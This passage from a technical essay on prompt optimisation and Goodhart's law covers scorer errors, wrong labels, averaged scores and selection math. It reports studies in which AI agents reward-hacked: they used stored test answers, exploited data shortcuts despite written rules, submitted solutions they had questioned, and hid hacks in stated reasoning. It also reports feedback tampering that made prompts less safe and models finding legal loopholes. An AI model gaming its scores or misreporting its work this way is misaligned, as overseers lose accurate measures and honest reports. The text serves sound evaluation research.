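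A single revision based on 36 labelled reports raised the pass rate for correct reports to between 80.6% and 83.3%, without losing any detections. When the model then went back to revising without labels, it removed what it had learned from them.

### Wrong labels and wrong targets

Labels can be wrong too. In Wahi's compliance work, a program labelled clauses by searching reviewers' feedback for a particular string. If the string was missing, the program labelled the clause compliant, even when the reviewer had described a violation.

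One agreement lacked tax clauses that the law of its jurisdiction required. The agent correctly flagged the omission, but the agreement was labelled compliant, so the judge recorded a false alarm. The optimiser then treated the correct warning as an error and deleted the tax rules from the prompt. The system's outputs matched the labels more closely, but it got worse at its job. Wahi gives no figures for this incident.

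To find the mistake, someone had to compare the labels with the reviewers' original comments. A more accurate judge would not have prevented the deletion, because this judge applied the label faithfully. Held-out cases might not have exposed the mistake either, because the same program would have mislabelled any that had the same gap in their feedback.

An attacker could do similar damage deliberately. Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?*, found that tampering with the feedback pushed optimised prompts towards unsafe behaviour much more than adding harmful requests to the tuning cases did.

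Their experiments without any tampering are just as relevant to ordinary users of optimisers, because the choice of score alone changed how safe the result was. They used TextGrad to optimise the prompt "You are a helpful assistant" on a set of harmful requests, then measured how often the model complied with other harmful requests. When the score was a reward model's helpfulness rating, compliance started at 7% and never rose above 5% in later steps. With the same reward model's correctness rating, compliance rose from 8% to a peak of 27%. With a different reward model's helpfulness rating, it rose from 8% to 24%.

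Zhao and colleagues suggest that the first helpfulness rating partly measured harmlessness, which would have rewarded the optimiser for adding refusals. The exact sizes of the effects are uncertain because Zhao and colleagues ran each experiment once and reported the highest value over 50 steps, which exaggerates any increase. But a builder might reasonably choose correctness as a score, and nothing in its name suggests that optimising it would make the assistant less safe.

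*AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) describes a more ordinary version of this problem, in which engineers ran the autoresearch pattern on a production system. An agent was improving a hierarchy of clusters, and its score measured how coherent the clusters were. Making more and smaller clusters raises coherence automatically, so the agent did that until the deep levels of the hierarchy held single items and nobody could use it. The engineers limited the number of levels and added a measure of usability, but none of the 15 runs met all three usability criteria at once in more than 150 iterations. They concluded that the criteria conflicted, which the single score had not shown.

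### Shortcuts to the answer

Some systems raise their score by finding the expected answers. In Wahi's early test runs, agents had access to stored results from previous evaluations, and some used the answers in them. On a contract suite, these runs passed all 47 cases, while the same instructions passed 32 (68.1%) in an isolated environment. Across six suites, the runs that used stored answers all scored 100%, while the isolated runs scored between 35.3% and 88.9%.

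The isolated environment also removed the agents' tools, so part of the gap may come from losing legitimate help. The stored answers must still explain some of it, because the exploited runs also passed a case that no system could pass without cheating. The expected answer for that case mistakenly reported a full stop in a standard preamble as a fatal violation. Once every version of a prompt scores 100%, the loop can no longer use the scores to separate good rules from bad ones.

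*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) studied shortcuts in the data rather than in the test environment. The researchers gave seven agents small prediction tasks, with instructions modelled on autoresearch. Each agent edited its solution, checked its score on a public test, and tried again until time ran out. The researchers then scored the solution on a hidden test where the shortcut did not work.

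In the first task, every row of data belongs to a particular source, such as a user or a device. The value to predict is

$$y = \beta^{\top}x + b_e + \text{noise}$$

where $x$ holds the row's features, $\beta$ describes how they affect the result, and $b_e$ is a fixed offset for source $e$. The features do not reveal the offset. But the same sources appear in the training data and the public test, so an agent can average a source's known values and use that as its prediction. The hidden test contains only new sources, for which no such average exists. In the second task, rows in the public test have near-copies in the training data. In the third, the labels are coin flips, so the honest result is an accuracy of about 50%.

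In half the runs, the prompt included a validity rule that warned against leakage, duplicates and overlapping sources. The table shows how often two judges classified the final solution as reward hacking, which means raising the score by exploiting a flaw in how it is measured.

| Agent | Without the validity rule | With the validity rule |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.9% | 73.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.9% | 65.0% |
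| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.8% | 62.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.1% | 58.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.2% | 37.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.1% | 59.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20.5% | 21.1% |
| All agents | 60.2% | 54.0% |

The rule lowered the average by only 6.2 points, and most of that drop came from GPT-5.4. Kimi's rates were low partly because more than half of its runs recorded no experiments.

The left-hand column is open to dispute. The basic prompt asked for the best score and banned any use of the public test's answers except through the scoring program, but it did not mention overlapping sources. A data scientist who expected the same customers to return would sensibly use their past values. The judges were also told to count a solution as reward hacking if ordinary optimisation had produced a gain that disappeared on the hidden test. So the 60.2% reflects how often scores failed to carry over to the hidden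 test more than how often agents knowingly cheated. The right-hand column is more worrying because those agents had a written rule against the shortcuts, and more than half of their solutions still used one.

Asking agents to assess the validity of each experiment as they logged it did not help either. The judges flagged 40 of 71 runs with this instruction and 35 of 63 without it. In an earlier pilot, asking agents to keep a log had seemed to stop the cheating, which fell from two runs out of three to none. Every BaitBench run included a logging instruction, but cheating was still common.

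In runs that both judges flagged, six of the seven agents had identified the shortcut or questioned the method in 88.4% to 100% of cases, depending on the agent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explicitly questioned the validity of its solution in 34.7% of these runs and submitted it anyway. Transcripts are therefore useful evidence, but they are not reliable. In the coding experiments of *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), some submitted code contained a reward hack that the model's stated reasoning left out or presented as legitimate.

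### Averages that hide a broken rule

A score can rise for honest reasons on most rules while one important rule gets worse. Suppose the refund shop adds a fifth rule, that replies must be polite, and starts to measure how often the assistant keeps each rule. The compliance score is now the average of the five percentages. An edit to the prompt gives these invented results:

| Rule | Before | After | Change |
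|---|---|---|---|
| Refund only within 30 days | 80% | 85% | +5 |
| Look up the order first | 75% | 80% | +5 |
| Give a reason for refusals | 85% | 90% | +5 |
| Be polite | 90% | 95% | +5 |
| Pass refunds above £200 to staff | 95% | 80% | −15 |
| **Average** | **85%** | **86%** | **+1** |

The average rises by 1 point ($(4 \times 5 - 15)/5 = 1$), so a gate that checks only the average accepts the edit. The assistant now mishandles 20% of large refunds, up from 5%.

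*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found that models trained on rubrics that add up points for separate criteria learn to collect points on easy criteria to make up for missing a critical one. Their medical answers covered more of the rubric than the untrained model's, but scored worse for appropriateness on physicians' criteria. In medicine and dialogue, the researchers could alter this decline by changing only how the points were combined, not the wording of the criteria, which is good evidence that adding up the points was at fault. The experiments changed the models' weights, but a prompt optimiser working on the same kind of total would also be rewarded for this trade.

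The failing rule may also go unnoticed until late. *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a training run in which the combined scores looked healthy for five steps while the model increasingly broke one structural requirement. The run failed at step 6. Tracking the error rate for that requirement would have given a warning before then.

A requirement left out of the score entirely gets even less protection. *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?* (2026) tested this with GEPA, MIPROv2 and TextGrad. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that need several documents to answer, the optimised prompts produced 1,110 new violations of a requirement to cite sources. Of these, 1,092 occurred because a program could not extract the required structured format from the system's output. Extraction failed for 29.5% of outputs under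 the optimised prompts, compared with 0.7% under the original prompt.

Most of the damage disappeared when the researchers raised the output limit to 1,024 tokens, which suggests that the lower limit had been cutting answers off. They added these analyses after seeing the results, so the explanation is less secure than a prediction made in advance, but the higher-limit test supports it well. The study is therefore weak evidence that optimisers generally sacrifice unscored rules. However, because the lower limit also applied during the search, the study does show that optimisers can select prompts that regularly produce unusable output.

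Averages over cases hide losses just as averages over rules do. In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026), an optimised prompt raised the average reward by 0.079 on 500 tasks that the optimiser had not seen. The score rose on 287 tasks, fell on 147 and stayed the same on 66. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) found that a net change of one answer could conceal up to 17 answers that had switched between right and wrong. In five of its nine configurations, the number of switches was at least five times the net change.

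Some of these changes are noise, since a model can answer the same question differently on a second attempt. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026) reduced that problem by running every test item 50 times, though it studied upgrades from one commercial model to another rather than changes of prompt. In the six comparisons where the average improved, between 4.4% and 8.3% of the items reliably got worse. At those rates, two or three of the refund shop's 40 conversations would get worse. Whether this is acceptable depends on which conversations they are, and the average doesn't show that.

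### Loopholes in the rules themselves

Sometimes the scorer applies the rules correctly, but the rules are flawed. The refund shop's assistant must refer any refund above £200 to a member of staff. It could pay a £300 refund as two refunds of £150, and a judge that checks each payment against the rule would approve both. If the shop then banned split refunds, the assistant could pay £150 in cash and £150 in vouchers.

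A model can find such strategies without further training. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* describes a 2024 result from Pan and colleagues, who showed that feedback loops can cause reward hacking "in context", with the weights fixed. The model sees the results of its earlier attempts in its prompt and adapts its next attempt to them. Wahi cites related work from the same year, which found that a model repeatedly asked to refine its own output can start to exploit its evaluator without being prompted to.

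Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, tested whether optimisation finds loopholes in the rules that govern people. They built 72 simulated environments. For 32 of these, they took real regulations and removed amendments that had closed loopholes. One of the 32 covers the Texas two-step, in which a company moves its liabilities into a new unit that then files for bankruptcy. The other 40 contain planted loopholes, half in invented institutions and half in fictional worlds.

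Each round of the experiment goes as follows:

1. A model reads the regulation, the scoring criteria and a list of banned strategies, and writes several plans to improve its outcome. Nothing in the prompt asks it to look for loopholes.
2. A second model translates each plan into actions, works out their consequences under fixed rules, and scores the result.
3. A plan that breaks a ban gets no reward. Any other valid plan gets 1 point if it beats the best result so far and 0.5 if it does not, plus up to 1 point for its rank among the other plans.
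4. For every successful exploit, the system writes a new ban and adds it to the list.

The researchers compared reinforcement learning on these rewards with three methods that do not change the model's weights, and gave all four the same number of attempts. Recall is the share of historical amendments for which a method found the matching loophole. Precision is the share of the method's strategies that matched a historical amendment.

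| Method | Changes the weights | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts, no feedback | No | 53.75% | 84.34% |
| Repeated prompting with the growing list of bans | No | 42.81% | 79.32% |
| EvoPrompt, which combines and mutates candidates | No | 53.44% | 78.73% |
| Reinforcement learning | Yes | 61.25% | 90.85% |

Liu and colleagues emphasise that reinforcement learning did best on both measures, but their other results matter more for anyone who optimises prompts. Even without feedback, the untrained model found more than half of the known loopholes, and reinforcement learning improved recall by only 7.5 points over simple repeated sampling. Some of these loopholes may have been in the model's training data, since they come from news reports, forums and policy documents. That would make them easier to find than an unknown loophole in a company's new rulebook.

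The measurements look reasonably sound for a simulation. The judge that matched strategies to amendments agreed with the human verdict on 93 of 100 pairs, and people accepted 89.8% of the sampled actions that the simulator inferred from the plans. The simulated consequences are still much simpler than those in a real market or court.

The list of bans grew the way many governance prompts do, with a new rule added after each incident. Liu and colleagues found that bans written by a model often closed a particular exploit without removing the mechanism behind it. New bans redirected the search towards subtler loopholes, and the process did not stabilise.

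## Why more search finds more of the scorer's errors

The faults described so far are specific to particular judges, programs and labels. But even a scorer with purely random errors will overrate the candidate an optimiser picks, and will overrate it more as the optimiser tries more candidates.

### Picking the best of 20

Suppose an optimiser proposes 20 candidates whose target quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3 points. Each candidate's compliance score is its target quality plus a random error. The errors are also normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 4 points, and are independent of quality. The figures are invented.

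The variances of independent quantities add, so the scores have a variance of $3^2 + 4^2 = 25$ and a standard deviation of 5. The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The winning candidate therefore scores about 5 × 1.87 = 9.3 points above average.

To see how much of that is real, write $v$ for a candidate's quality and $e$ for its error, both measured from the average, so that its score is $s = v + e$. The expected quality of a candidate with score $s$ is

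$$\mathbb{E}[v \mid s] = \frac{\text{Var}(v)}{\text{Var}(v) + \text{Var}(e)}\, s = \frac{9}{25}\, s = 0.36\, s$$

The optimiser picks the winner by score alone, so winning is no evidence of a candidate's quality beyond the score itself. The winner is truly better than average by 0.36 × 9.3 = 3.4 points, and the other 6 points are luck. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) interpret this formula as dividing the search effort between quality and noise in proportion to their variances.

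| Candidates tried | Winner's score above average | True improvement | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.8 | 2.1 | 3.7 |
| 20 | 9.3 | 3.4 | 6.0 |
| 100 | 12.5 | 4.5 | 8.0 |
| 1,000 | 16.2 | 5.8 | 10.4 |

A larger search still finds better candidates here, but the returns diminish quickly. Going from 20 candidates to 100 adds 3.2 points to the top candidate's score but just over 1 point to its quality. Reducing the standard deviation of the scoring error from 4 to 2 would improve quality slightly more, making the top-scoring of 20 candidates truly 4.7 points better than average.

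With random errors of this kind, a higher score always means higher expected quality, so the top scorer is still the best choice. Over-optimisation, where the score rises while quality falls, requires a different kind of error.

### Errors that favour some candidates

An error that is the same for every candidate does not harm the search. If the judge adds 5 points to every score, the candidates stay in the same order and the optimiser picks the same one. Wahi makes this point for best-of-n selection, where a constant error cannot make quality decline, however many answers the system draws. The extra points matter only when someone relies on the score itself, for example in a gate that requires 90%.

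Errors that favour some candidates over others do the damage. In the refund shop, the stock phrase was worth 6 conversations out of 40, or 15 points. Suppose that one candidate in 50 contains such a phrase and is otherwise average. The chance that at least one of 20 candidates contains it is

$$1 - 0.98^{20} \approx 0.33$$

With 100 candidates, there is an 87% chance that at least one contains the phrase the judge wrongly rewards. The phrase adds 15 points to a candidate's score, while the best of 20 ordinary candidates is typically only 9.3 points above average, so a candidate with the phrase usually wins. Running the tests again does not remove the extra points, because the judge makes the same mistake each time.

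Rare but enormous errors cause a related problem. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of a value above $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of $x$. Suppose the scoring error in the first example keeps its standard deviation of 4 but follows a heavy-tailed distribution (Student's t with three degrees of freedom), on a scale with no upper limit. A candidate that scores 20 points above average is then only about 2 points better in true quality, compared with 7.2 under normal errors. A candidate that scores 50 points above average is about 0.7 points better, compared with 18. Past a certain point, higher scores are evidence of larger errors and become less and less informative about quality.

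Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version. They take all outputs that score above a threshold and raise the threshold without limit. If the error is heavy-tailed, independent of quality, and has a sufficiently heavier tail than quality, the average quality of the selected outputs falls back to the average for unselected outputs. If the error is independent and has a light enough tail, as a normal distribution does, average quality grows without limit, provided quality itself has no upper bound. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also find that the tail of the error is decisive. They distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which over-optimising is useless for the real goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful.

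The formal result about heavy tails does not apply to a pass rate, which cannot be wrong by more than 100 percentage points. A pass rate can still mislead, because its errors may depend on quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which quality has a standard deviation of 1. The scorer adds an error with a standard deviation of 2 to any output within one standard deviation of average quality, and scores all other outputs exactly. The errors average zero at every level of quality.

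A score of 10 could then come from an output whose quality really is 10, which is a ten-standard-deviation event. It could also come from a near-average output with an error of a little over 9, which takes only about four and a half standard deviations and is vastly more common. However high the scores go, almost all the selected outputs have a quality of 1 or less. (The paper gives the limit as 0. It should be 1, because outputs at the top of the noisy range need the smallest errors, but the argument still holds.)

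Kwa and colleagues also tested two open reward models, which are trained to predict how people would rate an answer. The scores looked mostly light-tailed. Gao and colleagues had still found over-optimisation with such models, so Kwa and colleagues suspect that dependence between error and quality causes it.

### The four variants of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways optimisation can break the link between a measure and a goal. They often occur together but need different remedies, and all four could affect the refund assistant.

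**Regressional Goodhart** is the selection of lucky errors worked out above. If the shop tries 20 prompts, the winner will probably do worse in use than it did in the tests. Manheim and Garrabrant say this is unavoidable with any inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of theoretical problems with AI agents, says it seems the easiest variant to overcome, using Bayes' rule. Both can be true because the shop can't prevent the winner from being lucky, but if it knows the two variances, it can multiply 9.3 by 0.36 and expect an improvement of 3.4.

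**Extremal Goodhart** occurs when optimisation pushes a system beyond the range where the measure tracked the goal. In the shop's first transcripts, refusals with longer explanations may have been clearer, so a judge that favours length would have scored them correctly. An optimiser might then make the assistant quote the entire returns policy in every refusal, and customers would struggle to find the reason that applied to them. The judge's preference may have been a simplification that was only roughly true of short replies, or the relationship between length and clarity may change beyond some length. Manheim and Garrabrant treat these as separate cases and illustrate the second with wind gauges that give low readings in winds stronger than they were designed for.

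**Causal Goodhart** requires someone to intervene in the system, not just select from it. The stock-phrase edit is an example, because it adds the mention of a check directly to the reply rather than by prompting a look-up. Manheim and Garrabrant call this metric manipulation and compare it to a teacher who changes pupils' grades. In a milder form, a teacher trains pupils in general test-taking skills, which may raise their marks in two related tests but makes one mark a poorer guide to the other.

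**Adversarial Goodhart** involves other people with goals of their own. After the delivery-date edit, the date in the order record decides who gets a refund, so a dishonest customer could arrange a second delivery to restart the 30 days. The shop can also create the problem itself. If it paid a contractor a bonus for every point of compliance score, the contractor could fill the test suite with easy conversations. Manheim and Garrabrant compare such schemes to a story about colonial India, in which the authorities paid for dead cobras and people started breeding them.

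The stock phrase can emerge without anyone trying to fool the judge. The optimiser keeps whatever scores well, so it can exploit the judge's weakness without representing that weakness in any way.

### The gap between score and quality

Wahi defines the proxy gap as the difference between the expected score and the expected target quality. For a prompt $p$, let $S(p)$ be the average compliance score over all the cases the system will meet, which removes the luck of a small sample, and let $J(p)$ be target quality as before. The gap is

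$$g(p) = S(p) - J(p)$$

If the shop's 40 conversations were representative, the original rules and the delivery-date edit would both have a gap of 0, and the stock-phrase edit would have a gap of 15 points. When the original prompt $p_0$ already has a gap, $g(p) - g(p_0)$ is the part that optimisation added. The gap is meaningful only if score and quality use the same scale. Both numbers should still be reported separately, because the gap can widen while quality improves, as it did in the first example.

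One way to limit the gap is to limit how far the system's behaviour moves from where it started. The usual measure of that distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

$$K = \sum_y P(y) \log \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

Here $Q(y)$ is the probability that the original system gives answer $y$, $P(y)$ is the probability that the new one does, and the logarithm is natural. If the two systems behave identically, $K$ is 0.

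For best-of-n selection with $n$ draws,

$$K \le \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The formula follows from ranking. Let $u$ be the share of the original system's answers that score lower than a given answer. For a single random answer, $u$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the highest of $n$ answers, $u$ has density $nu^{n-1}$. The divergence is therefore

$$\int_0^1 nu^{n-1} \log\left(nu^{n-1}\right) du = \log n + (n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log u] = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

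because the average of $\log u$ under that density is $-1/n$. Gao and colleagues used the formula as an exact value. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) treats it as an upper bound, since ties and a limited number of possible answers make the true divergence smaller. The bound is 0.19 for two draws, 2.05 for 20 and 5.91 for 1,000, so it grows slowly.

Wahi combines this distance with a limit on the size of the errors. If the scorer's error on any single answer always lies within a range of width $M$, then

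$$|g(p) - g(p_0)| \le M\sqrt{K/2}$$

The proof has two steps. First, the average error can change by at most $M$ times the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two systems give to any set of answers. Second, this distance is at most $\sqrt{K/2}$ by Pinsker's inequality, a standard result.

For a pass-or-fail judge that sometimes passes bad answers but never fails good ones, $M$ is 1. If it makes both kinds of mistake, $M$ is 2. Even with $M = 1$, the inequality only limits the gap's growth to 31 points when the system picks the better of two answers. When it picks the best of 20, the limit is slightly more than 100 points, which rules nothing out. To guarantee that the gap grows by no more than 5 points, $K$ would have to stay below 0.005, so the inequality is useful mainly for systems that barely change.

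It also fails if errors have no limit. Kwa and colleagues prove that with heavy-tailed scores, a system can reach any average score while keeping its KL divergence from the original as small as one likes. Suppose scores follow Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, and the new system returns an answer that scores above 1,000 once in every 100 requests. The average score rises by at least 10, at a divergence of about 0.15. If the system instead returns an answer that scores above 100,000 once in every 10,000 requests, the average still rises by at least 10, but the divergence falls to about 0.002. Quality doesn't improve if those extreme scores come from errors.

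### Why a smaller change can be worse

The inequality sets an upper limit on how much the gap can grow, so it cannot show which of two changes does more harm. Wahi shows this with three possible outputs, all worthless. The scorer correctly gives the first and third a score of 0 but wrongly gives the second a 1. The original system produces each output a third of the time.

| System | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Divergence | Gap |
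|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0 | 0.33 |
| Large change | 70.0% | 15.0% | 15.0% | 0.280 | 0.15 |
| Small change | 33.3% | 40.0% | 26.7% | 0.013 | 0.40 |

The small change moves towards the output that the scorer overrates. The large change moves about 20 times as far, but away from that output, so the gap shrinks. Quality is zero throughout, so the example shows how much the scorer can overrate an output rather than a decline in quality.

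Limiting the number of edited words is weaker still, because it doesn't limit divergence. The stock-phrase instruction has only 12 words. If the original assistant opened 1 in 1,000 replies with that phrase, making it do so every time produces a divergence of at least $\log 1000 \approx 6.9$, which is more than best-of-n selection can produce with 2,000 draws. Changing "£200" to "£2000" adds a single character and lets the assistant pay large refunds that previously needed staff approval.

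Wahi lists other ways around a limit on edits. A single edit can replace a large block of text, many small edits can add up to a large one over several rounds, and a short rule can still contain a memorised detail from a test case. A limit on edits is useful because it makes the changes easier for people to review, but finding out how much behaviour has changed requires running both versions on the same cases and comparing the answers.

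### Two flawed scorers and five outputs

Wahi also gives a numerical example that is small enough to calculate exactly. A system can produce five outputs, and two scorers grade them.

| Output | Original probability | Target quality | Scorer A | Scorer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50.0% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30.0% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16.0% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
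| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Each scorer overrates one output by 0.90, but scorer A's worst mistake concerns the rarest output and scorer B's concerns the most common one.

With scorer A and two draws, the system returns output a only if both draws are a, which has probability $0.5^2 = 0.25$. It returns b if each draw is a or b and at least one is b, which has probability $0.8^2 - 0.5^2 = 0.39$. The same method gives 0.28 for c, 0.07 for d and 0.01 for e. Weighting each output's quality by these probabilities gives an average quality of 0.48, up from 0.31 with a single draw. Repeating the calculation for more draws gives the following results.

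| Draws | Scorer A: score | Scorer A: quality | Scorer B: score | Scorer B: quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.18 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| 20 | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| 4,096 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.00 |

With scorer A, a small search mostly replaces worthless outputs with good ones, and quality peaks at eight draws. After that, outputs d and e turn up often enough to displace c, and by 100 draws quality is below its starting level. With scorer B, the overrated output is already common, so quality falls from the start. Someone who checked scorer A on a few dozen ordinary outputs would probably never see output e, and would rate A the better scorer. They would be right for a search of eight draws, but the choice of scorer would hardly matter in a search of 4,096 draws.

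Wahi ran two other methods on the same outputs. One, a stand-in for training, could shift probability freely among the outputs. Under scorer A, it raised quality to 0.67 and then lowered it to 0.40. The other, a stand-in for prompt optimisation, could shift the probabilities only in one direction or its opposite, and only up to a fixed limit. Under scorer A, it ended with a quality of 0.60 because the limit stopped it before output e became dominant. Raising the limit by a quarter would have lowered quality to 0.57. Under scorer B, the same limit did not stop quality from falling to 0.04. Wahi does not claim that real prompts work this way, but the example shows that a limit chosen for one flaw may not protect against another.

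### When quality rises, falls or peaks

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, analyse how quality changes as best-of-n selection and similar methods push harder on a score. They call the pattern of a rise followed by a decline an inevitable property of a broad class of such methods. That is easy to misread as a claim about every imperfect scorer. As Wahi summarises the analysis, it allows four curves, depending on the conditions:

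- Quality keeps rising. A scorer with a constant error has this effect.
- Quality rises to a peak and then falls, as with scorer A.
- Quality falls from the start, as with scorer B.
- Quality falls and then recovers.

The last curve appears if scorer B gives output d 0.95 instead of 0.40, a small change that is not part of Wahi's example. Quality falls from 0.31 to 0.10 at eight draws, because the search at first finds mostly output a. Quality then recovers to 0.39 at 100 draws as the search finds the rarer and slightly better output d. A builder who stopped at eight draws would conclude that more search was harmful, while one who compared only 1 draw with 100 would conclude that it helped.

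Khalaf and colleagues also propose a remedy, which they call hedging, for the case where quality peaks. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, looks for the setting at which quality is highest, such as the best number of draws, and stops there even though more draws would raise the score. According to Wahi, HedgeTune needs an independent measure of quality to find that setting. The score alone is not enough, because scorer A's score in the table rises steadily through the peak.

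Gao and colleagues measured such curves in 2022, using GPT-3 models. Because human ratings would have been too expensive, they used the scores of a large reward model, with 6 billion parameters, as the "gold" reward. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the large model's preference labels, then optimised answers to score well on the smaller models. They could compute the gold reward for every answer, so they could see when it diverged from the smaller models' scores.

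The gold reward rose at first and then fell, both with best-of-n selection and with reinforcement learning. With $d = \sqrt{K}$ as the measure of distance, the curves fitted two formulas:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the method and the reward model. In the first formula, the reward peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data for up to 1,000 draws and then tested it at up to 60,000, which makes it more convincing than a curve fitted to all the data.

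Random errors alone could not have caused the decline. If those errors were normally distributed and independent of quality, the gold reward would have risen with the score at every point, like the 3.4 points in the first example. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the decline to extremal Goodhart. They attribute the difference between the two rewards' initial slopes to regressional Goodhart.

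Larger reward models, and those trained on more data, allowed more optimisation before the decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were barely better than chance. When a larger model wrote the answers, optimisation improved them less, but over-optimisation did not begin any sooner. Penalising KL divergence during training had about the same effect as stopping early. At the same divergence, reinforcement learning had produced less optimisation and less over-optimisation than best-of-n selection, so Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence to compare the two methods.

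Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with newer models and varied the number of training comparisons from 600 to 300,000. For each reward model, they recorded the highest gold reward at any number of draws up to 8,192. This peak grew roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is now the number of comparisons. That quantity increases by only 40% when the data increase 500-fold. For the smallest reward model, a formula based on $\log M$ fitted almost equally well, but growth is very slow under both formulas.

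Their theory treats optimisation as choosing the largest of many normally distributed values from noisy comparisons, much like the calculation at the start of this section. If quality has standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected improvement at divergence $K$ is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. For the 20 candidates with a standard deviation of 3, that limit is 6.1 points. Selecting with a perfect scorer would gain 5.6 points, and selecting with the noisy one gained 3.4. The theory also implies that the useful amount of divergence grows only with the logarithm of the amount of data. Beyond that, extra search mostly exploits what the reward model hasn't learned.

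Both experiments used another model in place of people, so they don't measure how that model's preferences differ from what people want. They also studied trained reward models and choices among answers, not prompts graded by a judge with a written rubric. The same mechanism applies to prompts, but the formulas and the position of the peak may not.

### What a plateau in the score means

Builders may be tempted to stop a search when the score levels off, on the assumption that quality has levelled off too. But a score with a maximum has to level off eventually, whatever happens to quality. Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, state the general result. If each round $t$ raises a measure $V$ that cannot exceed 1 by an amount $\eta_t$, then

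$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \eta_t \le 1 - V_0$$

where $V_0$ is the starting value, so the gains must shrink towards zero. The refund shop's original rules pass 28 of 40 conversations. A gate that demands a higher score can therefore accept at most 12 edits, whether those edits improve the service or only the wording.

We also cannot tell why a search has levelled off just from seeing that it has. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues found that the amount of code changed fell steadily from one saved change to the next in 401 AI-assisted programming sessions, but also in 9,395 sessions from before AI tools existed. A search may also stall because it has run out of things it can try, and may start to gain again when someone gives the system a new tool.

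Quality can be low, high or still changing while the score is flat. With scorer B, the score stays at 0.90 from eight draws onwards, when quality is already close to zero. An accurate scorer would produce the same flat line once the system had reached its best possible performance. If the gate allows ties, quality may keep changing long after the score has stopped.

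## Testing whether a gain holds beyond the tuning cases

When a search picks the prompt with the highest score, that score cannot confirm that the prompt is better, because luck and judge errors may have raised it. Builders therefore test the winning prompt on held-out cases, which the search did not use. This test detects only some false gains, and many of the held-out sets described below are so small that chance could explain the result.

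### What a sound test needs

Suppose the refund shop's optimiser proposes a third edit: "Refund order 4471, even though the purchase was 35 days ago." The order comes from one of the 40 tuning conversations, and the shop really did owe that customer a refund. The edit is correct but useless for anyone else. Different tests give different verdicts on the three edits:

| Edit | Tuning cases, staff with the log | New conversations, same judge | New conversations, staff with the log |
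|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery date | Better | Better | Better |
| Stock phrase | No change | Better | No change |
| Order 4471 | Better | No change | No change |

The shop needs both new conversations and a second kind of evaluator. If the same judge scores the new conversations, the test will expose the memorised order but not the stock phrase. Staff who can see the log would spot the phrase, but if they graded only the tuning cases, they would approve the refund for order 4471 and miss the memorisation. A different language model reading the same transcripts isn't a second kind of evaluator, because it doesn't have the log either. The shop could use a code check on look-ups or have staff grade a random sample with the log open.

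Fresh cases should also differ from the tuning cases in the ways that future cases will. If the shop splits one week's conversations at random, both halves may contain the same customers and the same courier delay. Conversations from a later week are a stricter test.

The new batch may be easier than the old one, so the original prompt has to run on it too, with the same model, tools and grader. For an AGENTS.md file, a baseline with no file is also useful, because an optimised file could score higher than the original and still do worse than no file. *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, by Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, studied whether such files help coding agents complete real tasks and, according to InfoQ (2026), concluded that they may often hinder agents. The paper recommends leaving out files written by a model and limiting human-written ones to details the agent could not work out for itself,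 such as unusual build commands.

The last requirement is repeated runs, because a model can pass a case once and fail it the next time. In a test published by the Agentic AI Foundation, the same agent ran on the same prompt five times in each of two copies of a software repository. The copies were identical except that one had a twelve-line AGENTS.md and the other, the baseline, had none.

### How much a pass rate varies by chance

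If a system passes a share $p$ of $n$ independent cases, the standard error of that pass rate is

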